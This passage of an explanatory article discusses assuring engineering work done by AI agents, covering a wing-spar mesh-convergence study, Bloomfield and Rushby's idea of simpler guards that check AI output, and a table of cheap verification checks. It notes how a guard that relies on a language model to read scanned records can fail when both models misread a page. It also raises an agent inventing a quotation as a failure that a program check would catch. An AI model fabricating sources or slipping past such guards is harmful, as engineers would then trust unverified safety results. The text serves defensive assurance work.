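| Result at the highest upward load | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | No |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | No |
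| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | Yes |

The flange (the flat strip along the spar's edge) reached 53% of its yield stress of 469 MPa. A checker that only compared stress with yield stress would have accepted this result, but the actual criteria required human judgement for all four stress results, at two load levels in each direction. The buckling results passed because they met their threshold and barely changed between meshes.

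The flange result also exposed a gap in the formalization. Tan had expected a local stress peak at the fixed end and excluded that area from the criterion. The highest remaining stress was at the loaded end, which the approved rule did not address. A later check of the middle of the flange found a change of only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. The stiffener stress, however, changed by about 13% even away from the flanges. Tan left the criteria unchanged and deferred any improvement to a new version and a new run.

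Tan applied the framework to the records of an earlier, much less orderly run of the same analysis, from April 2026. None of the 22 items had all the evidence it needed. Checks described in the records as formal or statistical verification turned out, on the surviving evidence, to be undocumented human decisions. A company that already uses agents might find similar problems in its own records.

The study is a demonstration by one author on one structure. Tan made the engineering judgements without independent review. One accepted program is almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed, and the study can't show that the process saves time because it includes no comparison with manual work. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that the process would satisfy a certification authority.

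### Guards that need AI to read their inputs

Tan names Bloomfield and Rushby's work as the closest to the framework. They argue that if engineers can have only weak confidence in a component, the rest of the system has to compensate. One option is a guard, a simpler component that checks the first one's behaviour and that engineers can justify by conventional means. Guards suit tasks where a result is hard to produce but easier to check.

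Another option is a second component that engineers develop independently. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to make a system safer, but they warn that the improvement is hard to quantify because the two components may fail together. Voting among language models likewise had a real benefit that was hard to predict. A guard, by contrast, can increase both safety and the confidence engineers can justify.

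*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes most of its examples from systems in operation, such as aircraft and self-driving cars, but it also applies its argument to design work. It says that how an AI system produced a design doesn't matter if properly assured verification tools accept it. It adds that a very original design, such as an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, may fall outside what the tools can analyse.

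They also point out that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognize other vehicles and may need AI to do so, which undermines the strong assurance it was meant to provide. The same weakness can affect the vessel checker. The weld rule works because the inspection records are already in a form that a program can read. If the company has only scanned pages and uses a language model to extract the extent of radiography, the checker depends on that model's reading and could accept E = 1.0 because both models misread the same page.

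Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that traditional software can check some AI-generated solutions, but note that it is hard even to specify a correct result for much of the general office work people give to language models. They want engineers to start from the whole system and its hazards, whereas Tan starts from single units of work and concedes that sound units do not by themselves make a structure safe. A company would need both approaches, because a hazard analysis might show that the vessel's cover is its weakest part, which a checker for the shell's limit would not detect.

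### Calculations that are cheap to check

A checker saves work only if checking is easier than producing the result.

| Work | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a finite-element model's equations | Put the solution back into the equations and measure the mismatch | Whether the equations describe the real structure |
| Writing a program that defines a shape | Measure the shape | Whether the shape suits the analysis |
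| Finding a light design that meets the stress limits | Analyse the final design once | Whether a lighter design exists |
| Calculating a pressure from four known inputs | Repeat the calculation | Whether the inputs are right |
| Finding a peak stress | Repeat the analysis with a finer mesh | Whether the supports and loads are right |
| Finding the weld type in scanned documents | Read the documents again | Whether the documents are complete |

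In the first three rows, checking the result takes much less work than producing it. For a model with 200,000 unknowns, for example, substituting the solution into the equations takes far less computing than solving them. But this check needs care, because in some structures a solution can almost satisfy the equations and still contain large errors.

Other quick checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. In the wing-spar study, the calculated forces balanced the applied loads in all 12 standard stress analyses, as they must in any correct solution, but the flange and stiffener stresses did not converge.

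In the last three rows, checking means doing the work again. This takes almost no effort for the pressure formula, but it also removes the reason to use an agent, because a checker that looks up S, E, t and R in trusted records can calculate the limit itself. Tan recommends keeping conventional software for such work, since AI adds nothing of value.

An agent is more useful for finding the inputs in a folder of mixed documents. There is no easy way to check this work completely, but a program can do part of the checking. The company could require the agent to quote the line that gives the extent of radiography and name the source document, and a program could confirm that the line appears there. This would catch an invented quotation and take an engineer straight to the quoted page. The engineer would still have to decide whether the document describes this vessel and whether a later record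 replaces it.
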